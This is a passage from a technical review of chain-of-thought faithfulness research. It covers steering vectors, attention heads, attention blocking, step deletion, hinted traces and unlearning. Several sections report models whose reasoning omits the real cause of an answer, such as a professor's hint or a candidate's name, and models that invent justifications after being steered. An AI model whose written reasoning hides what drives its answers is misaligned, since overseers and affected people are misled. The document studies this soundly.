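Even so, the lead over the word classifier doesn't mean that the activations contain information missing from the text. GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the text, so the text must contain whatever distinguishes them. Word counts are a weak baseline because they ignore word order and everything outside the segment, whereas activations also reflect the preceding text. When Jeong and colleagues stopped the first token of a segment from drawing on the 30 tokens before it, its score for the correct operation fell. A text classifier that could read the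 preceding sentences might therefore close much of the gap.

The probes support a more modest claim, that the model distinguishes these operations in a fairly simple way as it processes the text. Probes trained on correct traces also worked on segments with factual errors, scoring 0.955, compared with 0.971 on error-free segments from the same failed traces. This is consistent with the labels, which don't depend on whether a step is correct.

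### Steering with labelled segments

To test whether a direction affects what the model does, researchers can add it to the activations while the model is writing. They call this steering. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, took their directions from labelled segments of traces by distilled DeepSeek models:

1. GPT-4o labelled the traces for 500 tasks. The labels included backtracking, expressing uncertainty, testing an example and adding outside knowledge.
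2. For each label, the researchers averaged the activations over the labelled passages, including the token just before each passage, where the model is about to start the behaviour. They subtracted the average over all the traces.
3. They estimated how strongly the resulting direction would change the next-token probabilities at each layer, and picked the layer with the largest effect. They skipped early layers, where a direction mostly reflects particular words.
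4. They added the direction to the activations, or subtracted it, while the model worked on 50 new tasks.

Adding the backtracking direction made the models abandon their approach more often, and subtracting it made them do so less often. The directions for uncertainty and for testing examples similarly changed how often the models showed those behaviours. Labels assigned by reading the text can therefore be used to find directions that change the model's behaviour. However, Venhoff and colleagues measured the change by the share of tokens that received the label, so a direction that only made the model write "wait" more often could have scored well.

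*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) provides evidence against that simple explanation. Its backtracking direction came from the activations of the base model, before reasoning training. Adding the direction to the reasoning model made it backtrack, although the direction did not directly raise the probability of backtracking words. Directions from later layers did raise that probability but steered the model less effectively.

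A direction can control backtracking without being specific to it. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) examines the points where three 32-billion-parameter models proposed an answer. In about 87% of traces, a model proposed only one distinct answer, yet it proposed an answer about eight times per trace on average. The next word was a backtracking word such as "Wait" or "But" at least half the time after a proposal in the middle of a trace, but at most about 2% of the time after the last proposal.

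To derive a confidence direction, the researchers asked the model to rate its confidence in each proposed answer from 0 to 9, then subtracted the average activations for low ratings from those for high ratings. To derive a commitment direction, they subtracted the average activations for proposals in the middle of a trace from those for final proposals. The table shows the difference between adding and subtracting each direction, using the version that worked best for each model.

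| Model | Backtracking probability: confidence direction | Backtracking probability: commitment direction | Stated confidence: confidence direction | Stated confidence: commitment direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.585 | 0.556 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.645 | 0.641 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| R1-Distill 32B | 0.744 | 0.814 | 6.1 | 0.6 |

The confidence direction controlled backtracking about as well as the direction derived from the behaviour itself, but the commitment direction had little effect on stated confidence. Steering towards confidence from a mid-trace proposal onwards cut about four later proposals and 1,300 tokens per trace, with little loss of accuracy. Steering away from confidence added almost five proposals and about 2,500 tokens.

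"Backtracking" may describe what a reader sees better than what the model represents, which could be closer to confidence. But confidence doesn't explain much of the backtracking that occurs without steering. The rank correlation between stated confidence and stopping was only 0.15, and the highest possible value was 0.59 because so few proposals are final. Steering shows that pushing the model's internal activity along a direction can change behaviour, but whether the model stops may normally depend on other factors.

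### Heads that focus on a few sentences

Attention, the operation that brings in information from earlier positions, takes place in units called heads. The model Bogdan and colleagues studied has 48 layers of 40 heads each, or 1,920 heads in all. At each token, every head distributes weights that sum to 1 over the current token and the tokens before it, and takes in more information from positions with larger weights. One head might put most of its weight on the previous word, and another on a sentence several paragraphs earlier.

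The researchers averaged these weights over all the tokens in each pair of sentences. They then calculated how much attention each sentence received from later ones, leaving out its closest neighbours. In some heads, most sentences get little attention and a few get a lot. They measured this concentration with kurtosis, the average of ((x − μ)/σ)⁴, where x is a sentence's attention score, μ the mean score and σ the standard deviation. The fourth power makes kurtosis large when a few values are far above the rest. They call the heads with the highest kurtosis receiver heads.

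Receiver heads tend to focus on the same sentences. The attention scores of the top 16 heads had an average pairwise correlation of 0.60, though randomly chosen heads also reached 0.45. These heads attended most to planning, uncertainty-management and self-checking sentences, and little to calculations. This partly matches the ranking by counterfactual importance, where planning and uncertainty management also ranked above calculation, but self-checking ranked low.

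A sentence's position could explain some of the pattern. Later sentences share attention with more text, which lowers their scores, but they are also closer on average to the sentences that follow them, which raises their scores. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that this invalidated their results, but their only correction was to leave out each sentence's closest neighbours.

To test whether receiver heads matter for reasoning, they switched off 512 heads and had the model solve 32 problems. Accuracy fell from 64.1% to 27.7% when they switched off the heads with the highest kurtosis, and to 37.3% when they switched off the same number of other heads in the same layers. Switching off 128 heads made no significant difference in either case. Receiver heads seem to matter somewhat more than other heads, but the effect appears only when more than a quarter of the model's heads are switched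 off.

### Blocking attention to a sentence

Heavy attention to a sentence doesn't prove that the sentence affected what followed. In their other method, Bogdan and colleagues keep the text of the trace fixed but block all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every layer and head. They use KL divergence to compare the model's predictions at each later token with its normal predictions. They then average the logarithm of this divergence over a later sentence's tokens to measure how much that sentence depends on the blocked one. Because the text between the two sentences stays the same, the method is meant to measure only direct effects.

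In the real trace about 66666, blocking sentence (12) markedly affected sentence (66), more than fifty sentences later. In (12), the model decides to check its 20 bits, and in (66), it suggests that leading zeros explain the discrepancy. The researchers see this as part of a circuit for self-correction. However, (12) already mentions a possible "leading zero", so the link may partly come from the model reusing that phrase.

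They also compared both attention methods with resampling.

| Comparison with resampling | Average rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention to a sentence, with its effect on later sentences | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Attention blocking, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Attention blocking, pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |

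The correlation for attention blocking was positive in 19 of the 20 traces, so it is unlikely to be chance. Noise in the resampling estimates would also make the measured agreement lower than the true agreement. But a rank correlation of 0.20 means that one method's ranking of pairs accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other's, and 0.34 means about 12%. These correlations are evidence that the methods tend to agree, but they don't justify using attention blocking instead of resampling to decide whether one particular sentence influenced another.

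The distance between sentences could explain some of the agreement. If a sentence's influence fades as the trace goes on, both methods will give nearby pairs higher scores than distant ones, even if their scores don't otherwise match. Restricting the comparison to pairs fewer than five sentences apart reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### Attention and the reader's arrows

In the ReasoningFlow study, Lee and colleagues had the same problem when they compared attention blocking with the arrows in their graphs. They calculated blocking scores for pairs of steps in QwQ-32B's traces on AIME problems and tested whether high scores predicted arrows. The scores predicted arrows better than random guessing, but not significantly better than a rule that ignores content and connects each step to the one, two or three steps just before it. They conclude that the distance between steps was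 the main reason the scores matched the arrows.

Errors in the graphs might explain this result, since a language model drew the arrows and reached an F1 of only 0.646 against human annotation. That score also counts a correct arrow as an error if its label is wrong, so the connections themselves are probably more reliable. Random mistakes in the arrows would shrink any lead that attention blocking had over the nearest-step rule, but wouldn't erase it. A bias towards drawing arrows from nearby steps in unclear cases could erase it, because that bias would favour the rule.

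Attention blocking is also an imperfect measure, because the model was never trained with sentences hidden and may react to the strange input as well as to the lost information. The score also averages over every token in the later step, including tokens that depend mainly on grammar and the last few words. A logical premise may affect only one number in a sentence of twenty tokens, so averaging can dilute its effect.

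When a trace repeats a fact, the labels and a blocking experiment can disagree even if both are done properly. The real 66666 trace mentions "20 bits" in sentences (8), (11), (42) and (64). An annotator who must choose the smallest sufficient set of premises will draw an arrow from only one of them. If a researcher blocks that sentence, the score may be close to zero because the model can still read the number in the others.

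The poor match therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the premises a reader would point to. Comparing pairs of steps that are the same distance apart in the 31 hand-annotated traces could settle part of the question.

### The smallest set of steps that still works

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) delete reasoning steps to find a small set from which the model can still reach the right answer. They define the steps in that set as important. They tested five open-weight models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems, HARP and MATH-500.

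A set of steps T has to pass two tests. Its sufficiency is the share of correct answers when the model sees only the question and T, and has to answer at once. The researchers sample five answers and require at least four to be correct. This test alone would accept the single sentence "The answer is 19", so they also require T to be something that the model might plausibly have written:

attainability(T) = 1 − (PPL(T) − PPL(full trace)) / (PPL(bare answer) − PPL(full trace)).

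PPL stands for perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under the model, given the question. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. The full trace has an attainability of 1, and the correct answer with no reasoning before it has 0. Suppose the full trace has a perplexity of 2 and the answer alone has 12. A set of steps with a perplexity of 4 then has an attainability of 1 − 2/10 = 0.8, just enough to pass.

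The researchers kept only problems that a model solved with reasoning but nearly always failed without it. They deleted any step that revealed the answer by itself, and dropped traces that then no longer worked. They cut each remaining trace at the earliest point where it passed both tests, which left between 34% and 64% of the steps on average.

A trace with p steps has 2ᵖ possible subsets, far too many to test, so they used a greedy search, which makes one choice at a time without looking ahead:

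1. Measure the influence of each step on each later one by a gradient, which estimates how much small changes to the earlier step's input would change the probabilities of the later step's tokens.
2. Start from the last step and add the earlier steps that influenced it most, then the steps that influenced those, and so on. Keep the smallest collection found this way that passes both tests.
3. Try to delete the remaining steps, starting with the least influential. Make a deletion permanent if the set still passes both tests.
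4. Stop when no single step can go.

In the short invented trace, sentences (7) and (8) reveal the answer, so the method removes them first. The search might then reduce the rest to (3), "So that makes 5 × 4 = 20 bits", and (6), which says that a leading zero does not count. It would drop (4), "Wait, check the leading digit", although the model might never have written (6) without it. The method looks for the text the model needs to answer immediately, so it tends to keep results rather than the plans that led to them. Counterfactual importance measures how a sentence affects what the model goes on to write, and could rank (4) much higher.

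Nikankin and colleagues compared this search with one guided by Gemini 2.5 Pro's reading of the trace and one that tried deletions in random order. The table gives the size of the final set as a percentage of the shortened trace.

| Problems | Search guided by | GPT-OSS-20B | R1-Distill 1.5B | R1-Distill 7B | R1-Distill 14B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | Gradients | 23.0 | 26.4 | 27.0 | 28.1 | 26.3 |
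| HARP | Random order | 26.2 | 29.7 | 29.2 | 32.1 | 24.1 |
| HARP | Gemini | 31.7 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 40.7 | 35.3 |
| MATH-500 | Gradients | 30.8 | 22.1 | 23.1 | 27.8 | 18.0 |
| MATH-500 | Random order | 33.4 | 26.0 | 24.8 | 30.0 | 21.8 |
| MATH-500 | Gemini | 42.5 | 31.4 | 35.0 | 41.6 | 34.1 |

When gradients ranked the steps, the search could delete at least two thirds of them on average. But a random order came within about four percentage points every time and did better once, so most of the reduction comes from redundancy in the traces, not the ranking. Gemini's ranking always did worse than random order. Perhaps it led the search to delete steps that look redundant to a reader but that the model was using, which made other steps necessary.

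The outcome rarely changed when the researchers deleted only one step from a trace. It usually didn't change either when they replaced the step with filler, paraphrased it, or substituted its average activations from other contexts. They attribute this to redundancy, since the model can usually recover the answer from other steps. Someone who tested deletions one at a time could therefore conclude that no step mattered, even though deleting several together would make the answer wrong.

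Redundancy also makes the idea of an important step less clear. If two steps contain the same fact, the search deletes whichever it tries first and has to keep the other, so which one counts as important depends on the order of the search.

### Predicting which steps matter

Nikankin and colleagues used the search results to train probes. They labelled the steps left at the end as important and those excluded in the gradient-based selection as removable. They left out the steps later deleted one by one, which made up roughly 40 to 50% of each shortened trace, so the probes only had to separate clear cases.

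The probes correctly classified 80% to 84% of steps from their activations, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to between 57% and 76% without the question and the preceding steps. A step's activations can't depend on later text, so the information the probes use is available before the model has written anything that uses the step.

The search used gradients computed inside the model, so the probes might only have learned to recognise which steps have large gradients. To check this, the researchers trained new probes on labels from the random-order search, which uses no gradients. These probes reached 75% to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for completely random labels, which convincingly answers the concern about circularity. A smaller concern is that the researchers seem to have split the data by step and not by problem, so a probe could be tested on steps from traces it had seen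 in training. They also report each probe's best result over its training run, which makes the scores slightly too high.

Gemini classified steps correctly at most 60% of the time from the text, even when given the whole trace. Nikankin and colleagues infer that the text alone is probably not enough. But the probes were trained on thousands of labelled examples, and Gemini was given none. Gemini was also prompted to judge whether later sentences would lose their logical support, and a step can provide logical support that the model doesn't need. A fairer comparison is with ModernBERT, a small text model trained on the same labels as the probes. It did better when given the context, but still not as well as the probes.

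Their own results suggest that the text does contain information about which steps are important. They fed one model's traces to a second model and trained a probe on the second model's activations. This probe predicted the first model's important steps about as well as a probe on the first model did, even though the second model received only the text. The information may therefore be easier to extract from activations, because a model that can solve the problem has already interpreted each step.

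The researchers also checked whether a step's importance was related to its type. They sorted steps into filler, verification, planning, computation and fact retrieval, and found little correlation between any of these categories and the probe's predictions. This suggests that labels may be a poor guide to importance, but the categories were defined only by lists of phrases. A step counted as computation if it contained a word such as "calculating" or "substituting", so "6×65536=393216" would not have counted. Labels based on what each step does might correlate better with importance, but Nikankin and colleagues got inconclusive results when they tried to group the important steps by function.

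## What an edit can and cannot show about the computation

A model can get from a prompt to an answer by two routes. One runs through the text it writes:

prompt → early computation → reasoning text → later computation → answer

The other leaves the text out:

prompt → later computation → answer

The direct route runs from the prompt to the answer through attention, because the prompt stays available while the model writes its answer. A model whose training data included the 66666 question might recall 19 this way, while another model might need sentences (2) to (7) of the invented trace. Many answers probably depend on both routes.

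An edit tests whether the reasoning text affects the later computation. The researcher keeps the prompt fixed, changes the reasoning text and checks whether the answer changes. But faithfulness depends mainly on how the earlier computation produced the text, because that determines whether the text states what the model is relying on. Editing the finished text can't test this, since the computation that produced the original words is already over.

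In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues introduced the edits that much later work builds on. They cut traces short and asked for an answer, added mistakes, and replaced the text with dots. They took an unchanged answer as a sign that the model wasn't using its reasoning. Researchers still use all these edits, but they now apply them to single sentences as well as whole traces, often prefer replacements the model might have written itself, and also intervene on activations and weights. They made these changes largely because the result of a text edit is ambiguous whether or not the answer changes.

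### When the answer stays the same

An unchanged answer has at least five explanations:

- The model doesn't use the step. If the trace also mentioned that base 16 is called hexadecimal, deleting the remark should change nothing.
- The same information is available elsewhere. If a researcher changes 19 to 18 in sentence (7) but leaves "The answer is 19" in (8), the model can copy the 19 from there.
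- The model writes the content again. Without "Wait, check the leading digit", it may still bring up the leading zero two sentences later, as happens with highly resilient content.
- The model rejects the new text. After "The digit 6 is 1110 in binary", it may point out that 1110 is fourteen, or simply carry on with 0110.
- The answer was already settled. If the model recalled 19 from training, sentences (4) to (7) could contain almost anything.

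Each explanation calls for a different test. Deleting several steps together can reveal duplicated content that single-step deletions miss. Repeated resampling addresses cases where the model regenerates the deleted content. Forcing an answer just before the step shows whether the model already favoured that answer.

Rejected edits are especially misleading because the model has to read an edit to reject it. In *Schrödinger's CoT* (2026), Kang, Musker and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers step by step, changed a digit in one step, and let the model continue. In the 60 continuations they examined, the model openly corrected the error in 73.3%, carried it through to a wrong answer in 3.3%, and reached the right answer without acknowledging the error in 23.3%. A test that compared only final answers would count nearly all of these traces as unaffected by the edit, including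 those in which the model openly corrected it.

### When the answer changes

A changed answer shows that the model reads the new words, but not that the original words reported its reasons. If someone changes both 19s in the trace to 18 and the model answers 18, it may just have copied the number. When it wrote the original trace, it could still have recalled 19 from training and written the remark about the leading zero to fit.

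*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five small models without special reasoning training on yes-or-no tasks, one of which asked whether a statement about history contained an anachronism. On this task, reasoning first raised accuracy by at most about four percentage points for four of the five models. Replacing a trace with three dots changed the models' answers in no more than a fifth of cases, but replacing it with a trace that argued for the opposite answer changed every model's answer more than half of the time. The models evidently followed the reasoning they were given without needing their own. Someone who ran only the second test could easily have concluded that the original reasoning had produced the answers.

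An edit can also change the answer by disrupting the text, regardless of what the edit contains. Von Recum and colleagues found that even paraphrases lowered accuracy. A test of a false step therefore needs a comparison in which the same step is reworded without changing its meaning.

### Words and stored activations

Changing a word also changes the activations stored at its position, which later positions draw on. The activations at "19" in sentence (7) presumably encode the number, and may also encode other results the model computed there, such as whether the calculation agrees with the earlier 20. Replacing 19 with 18 replaces all of this at once. If the answer changes, the cause may be the new number or the loss of the other information.

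Deletion has the same problem, and it also removes positions where the model could have done more computation. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replace the whole trace with a single ellipsis, which they found more reliable than repeated filler. But if the answer then changes, the model may have needed the content of the trace or only the extra positions for computation.

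Researchers can instead leave the text alone and overwrite the activations at its positions. *Bypassing the Rationale* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026) compared the resulting loss of performance with the loss from matched control changes. In some cases, the difference was close to zero despite a plausible trace, which suggests that the model reached its answer without using the text. Models trained for reasoning tended to depend on these positions more than larger models without that training did. However, overwriting activations removes their information about the words along with everything else they contain, so this method measures only the combined effect.

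A researcher can isolate the contribution of the words by keeping them and having the model recompute the activations in a prompt that lacks the information of interest. If the effect remains, the wording alone is enough to produce it.

### Moving a hinted trace to a clean prompt

Macar and colleagues used this approach in the professor experiment described earlier. They had a distilled 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answer each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of answers choosing the professor's wrong option by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they took one trace from a hinted run that didn't mention the professor and placed it after the prompt without the hint. They cut the trace after every sentence and sampled 100 endings from each cut.

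Moving the text does not carry over any activations from the hinted run, so any increase in how often the model chooses the professor's option must come from the wording. The increase was usually gradual, with no one sentence responsible for most of it. Across the full set of traces, the word "Wait" also appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained the hint. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning and think the hint slightly biases many choices, including which facts the model recalls and whether it goes back over a step.

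On the 66666 question, a hint that a professor favours 20 might only make the model less likely to write sentence (4). The model would then stop at 20, and the trace would contain three ordinary sentences and an answer. An auditor looking for a lie wouldn't find one, because the hint worked by removing a check.

The gradual increase is weaker evidence for this account than it seems. All 40 traces ended at the professor's option, and traces selected for their ending will on average move towards it even without a hint. Bachmann and colleagues' successful traces did so for the same reason. The experiment lacks a control set of unhinted traces that happened to end at the same wrong option. If those traces behaved the same way when moved, the gradual increase would reflect how this model approaches answers in general. The drop in "Wait" doesn't have this problem, because it comes from the full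 set of traces.

In their résumé study, Macar and colleagues examined how a candidate's name influenced Qwen3-8B's decisions about whether to interview applicants for an IT job. They kept each résumé the same but varied the name between stereotypically Black and White, and female and male. Reasoning traces almost never mention bias of this kind. For eight résumés on which the model's decisions varied, they compared the sentences it wrote about Black women and White men. Kinds of sentence that were more common for one group tended to have effects in the same direction as the known difference in decisions between the groups, but the correlation was only 0.25.

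In a separate regression, the presence or absence of these kinds of sentence accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between the groups. The result was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. This percentage may overstate how much of the bias the sentences caused, because a regression can also attribute part of the difference to sentences that only announce a decision, such as "Therefore, the answer is no".

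Both studies show part of how a cause the trace doesn't mention affected the answer, which reading the trace could not reveal. But the researchers had to know the cause in advance. They could look for the effects of the professor and the names because they had put both in the prompts.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava object to calling a trace unfaithful just because it omits a hint. They argue that a short text can't list everything that affected an answer, so an omission may only mean that the account is incomplete. To find out whether such traces still carry the hint's effect, they measured the two routes separately. Let c be a trace written without the hint, c′ a trace written with the hint that doesn't mention it, and p the probability of the hinted answer. Then

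direct effect = average of [ p(hint, c) − p(no hint, c) ],

effect through the text = average of [ p(no hint, c′) − p(no hint, c) ].

Suppose p is 0.10 with no hint and the ordinary trace. If adding only the hint raises it to 0.25, the direct effect is 0.15. If swapping only the trace raises it to 0.40, the effect through the text is 0.30. (The two don't have to add up to the total effect, since the hint and the trace may reinforce each other.)

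When the hint came from a professor, its effect through the text was significant for all three small models on all three question sets. This effect was larger than the direct effect in some cases and smaller in others. When the hint was in the prompt's metadata, the direct effect was usually larger. Some of the effect through the text may be copying, because a trace that led to the hinted answer may also state that answer.

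Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces per question to see whether any would mention the hint. For Gemma-3-4B, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned the professor was close to 90%. It stayed below 50% for the other two small models, and extra samples hardly raised it for other kinds of hint. They interpret the increase for the professor as a sign that the traces are incomplete. But only 36% of the mentions their automatic judge reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Drawing more samples also gives such a judge more chances to report a false mention.

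They are right that a trace can be useful without being a full explanation. A trace that omits the professor may still contain the argument that moved the model towards the answer, and changing that argument may change the answer. But under the definition of faithfulness used here, a trace that carries an influence without reporting it is not faithful to that influence. An engineer who wants to predict the effect of the text may not need to know about the professor, but a rejected job applicant who asks for the reason needs to know if it was their name.

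### Answers that come before the reasoning

The direct route matters most when the model favours an answer before it writes anything. Cox and colleagues trained probes to predict the final answer from activations at the last token before the reasoning. The AUC was at least 0.98 for anachronisms and for judgements of social behaviour, between 0.81 and 0.96 for sports questions, and between 0.69 and 0.88 for logical deduction. Reasoning generally improved accuracy most on logical deduction, which may explain why the answer was harder to predict in advance there.

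They then steered the models along the probe's direction. This changed answers more often than equally strong steering in unrelated directions, and the models often made up facts to support the new answer. In one trace, the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. But they steered at every position after the prompt, including where the model wrote its answer, so some of the effect on the answer may have been direct rather than through the reasoning. In the one reasoning model they tested, steering rarely changed the answer.

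Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how reasoning models decide whether to call an external tool. A probe could sometimes read the decision before the first reasoning token. Steering reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning often justified the new decision.

A successful probe shows that the answer is predictable, but not that the model has settled on it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction for arithmetic. Probes could recover information about carried digits partway through, but the model's answer when interrupted kept changing and usually became reliably correct only near the end.

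Interrupting the model avoids relying on a probe. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) forced an answer before the reasoning and after every sentence. It reports that Qwen3-4B's answer changed on only 32% of questions, and that the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. The results varied widely by task. The answer never changed on 98% of questions about which tool to use, 59% of multiple-choice questions and 19% of mathematics problems with mostly numerical answers. Luck explains some of the stability on multiple-choice questions, because a guess has a fair chance of matching the final answer.

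Difficulty also made a large difference to how far the text lagged behind the probe in *Reasoning Theater* (2026), by Boppana, Ma and colleagues. They predicted the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from partial traces in three ways: with a probe, with forced answers, and with a language model that only read the text. On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probe was accurate from the start, long before the text indicated an answer. On the harder GPQA questions, the probe and the text-only model improved together. The mismatch between these two, measured by how fast their accuracies rose, was 0.417 for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS-120B it was 0.435 and 0.227, so that model's text lagged somewhat even on hard questions.

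Boppana and colleagues also found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in traces where the probe's prediction shifted considerably. These passages therefore seem to reflect real uncertainty about the question as a whole. Their results were inconsistent on whether the shifts happened at the same points as the backtracking.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) looked only at traces where reasoning clearly helped. Confidence in the final answer typically jumped at a single sentence, after 13% to 23% of the tokens for a Gemma model and 43% to 68% for GPT-OSS-20B. The paper describes the reasoning after the jump as epiphenomenal, meaning it has little or no influence on the answer.

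To test this, they altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on the 2025 AIME problems. Changing 20% of the numbers before the boundary left the answer unchanged in 61% of runs, while changing the same share after it left the answer unchanged in 95%. With half of the numbers changed, the answer survived in 27% and 72% of runs. But the two conditions also differed in whether the model had an intact section to rely on. When the researchers altered the earlier part, they removed everything after the boundary, whereas when they altered the later part, they kept the whole earlier part intact. The comparison therefore shows that the earlier text is enough to produce the answer, but not that the later text has no influence. Changing half of the later numbers still altered the answer in 28% of runs.

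### Steps with little measured effect

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tried to identify which individual steps affect the answer. They slightly alter the numbers in a step and force an answer immediately afterwards. They do this once with the preceding text intact, to see whether the step is necessary, and once with the numbers in the preceding text altered too, to see whether the step can lead to the answer without support. The true-thinking score is the average size of the two effects:

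score = ½ ( |p(C, s) − p(C, s′)| + |p(C′, s) − p(C′, s′)| ).

Here p is the probability of the model's original answer, C is the preceding text, s is the step, and a prime marks an altered version. In an example with invented probabilities, changing sentence (7) to give 18 bits might lower the probability of 19 from 0.95 to 0.65 when (1) to (6) are intact, and from 0.70 to 0.10 when the earlier numbers are also altered. The score would then be ½ (0.30 + 0.60) = 0.45.

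Zhao and colleagues call steps with a score of 0.005 or less decorative. On a set of mathematics problems, these made up nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps, about 35% of Kimi K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, and some were self-checks. High scores were rare. For a distilled 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on AIME problems, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

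The score does identify text that a model can do without. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. The researchers also trained a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model on the shortened traces. They report a 66% cut in length, but their figures show a fall from 732 to 488 tokens, which is a cut of one third.

Calling a low-scoring step "decorative" is too strong, because a low score means only that the answer didn't change, which could have any of the explanations listed earlier. A calculation may score low because the model can redo it from the preceding text. Scores based on forced answers also tend to be low for early steps whose benefits come later, which may be why later steps scored higher on average. Small changes to numbers can't alter "Wait, check the leading digit", which contains no number but could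 decide whether the model answers 19 or 20.

A step's words alone don't determine its influence. Zhao and colleagues steered the activations of individual steps along a direction that separates high-scoring steps from low-scoring ones. This could make a model use a self-check that previously had no effect and correct an earlier error.

### Unlearning a step

Removing a fact from the trace doesn't remove it from the model. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore changed the weights instead:

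1. Have the model reason about a multiple-choice question, and split the trace into sentences.
2. For each sentence separately, train a copy of the model to make its content words less likely, much as in the step-credit method described earlier.
3. Ask each copy for an answer without any reasoning text.
4. Count the trace as faithful if unlearning at least one sentence changes the answer.

They tested four models with up to 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions, and also inserted mistakes into the traces, as Lanham and colleagues had done. Unlearning changed the answer more often than inserted mistakes did in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. For Llama-3-8B on the science questions in OpenbookQA, unlearning changed the answer for 44.3% of traces, compared with 18.0% for inserted mistakes. For Phi-3 on StrategyQA, unlearning changed it less often, for 22.2% of traces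 compared with 49.7%.

Damage to the model doesn't seem to explain most of this. General accuracy barely changed, and Llama-3-8B gave the same answers to 97.7% of unrelated OpenbookQA questions after unlearning a sentence. The traces had about five sentences each, so random damage at that rate would change at least one answer for about 11% of traces, far below the observed 44.3%. Some sentences state the answer, which is a bigger concern. Unlearning "The answer is 19" would make 19 less likely even if the rest of the trace had nothing to do with how the model reached that answer.

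This test concerns the direct route, because the altered model answers without writing a trace. If unlearning "a leading zero does not count" changes the direct answer from 19 to 20, the model probably relies on that fact even when it writes nothing. The test can't show whether the model also uses the sentence after writing it. For the same reason, Tutek and colleagues had to restrict the test to questions that the model answers the same way with and without reasoning. They also warn that the answer may stay the same because the unlearning failed or because the model had another valid way to reach it.

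In the step-credit method, Li and colleagues keep the text before the step in place, which makes the method more suitable for mathematics, where a step often depends on earlier results. They want to know whether the computation behind a step shapes the model's expected answer, or whether the earlier text produces the step and the answer separately, which would make the step a by-product. Their interpretation depends on the assumption that making a sentence less likely also suppresses the computation behind it.

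### When the test changes the mechanism

Kang and colleagues argue that an edit can make a model stop using a step it would normally use. In another experiment on the addition problems, they changed a digit in one step and looked only at the next number the model wrote. On average, that number matched the altered digit 39.3% of the time. Even where the model only had to copy the final sum, it wrote the original number about half the time. They infer that the model had already worked out the sum independently of the trace, but the altered trace still contained correct numbers from which the model could have recalculated it.

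They then examined one addition step more closely. An edit to this step normally carried over into the result 21.1% of the time. They then forced the model to use attention patterns recorded on other, unedited problems, so that it would read the altered digit as it normally reads a correct one. This raised the figure to 73.3%. With patterns recorded on edited problems, the figure was 14.7%, so using recorded patterns was not enough by itself to cause the increase.

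The layer also mattered. The model mostly used the altered digit when the researchers introduced it in the middle layers, and mostly produced the original result when they introduced it earlier or later. Kang and colleagues suggest that the early layers check the digit against the rest of the text and that the model then shifts its attention away from the digit if it is faulty.

One could also say that the mechanism stays the same and always includes a comparison, which only affects the result when the numbers disagree. Under either description, the ordinary edit greatly understates how much the model relies on this step in an unedited trace. The result comes from one step of a simple task that the model may be able to do without writing anything down, so the size of the effect could be very different elsewhere. The opposite error is also possible. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in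 which changing activations switched on a pathway the model doesn't ordinarily use.

### Matching edits to conclusions

| Edit | What a clear effect supports | Control it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the model and force an answer | Which answer the model favours at that point | Rollouts that let the model finish |
| Replace the trace with filler | The answer needs something from the trace | Filler of the same length, to allow the same amount of computation |
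| Insert a false step | The model reads and uses the new words | A harmless rewrite in the same place, and a check for open corrections |
| Delete a step | The remaining text can't fully replace it | Deletion of a random step; if nothing changes, deletion of duplicates too |
| Resample a step with a different meaning | The step affects where the model ends up | Resampled steps with the same meaning, and a check that the idea doesn't return |
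| Move a hinted trace to a prompt without the hint | The wording alone can carry part of the hint's effect | Unhinted traces that end at the same answer |
| Change activations but keep the text | Something stored at those positions affects the answer | Equally large changes in unrelated directions or at other positions |
| Unlearn a step's content | The model relies on that content, even if it isn't written down | Unrelated questions, and separate results for sentences that state the answer |
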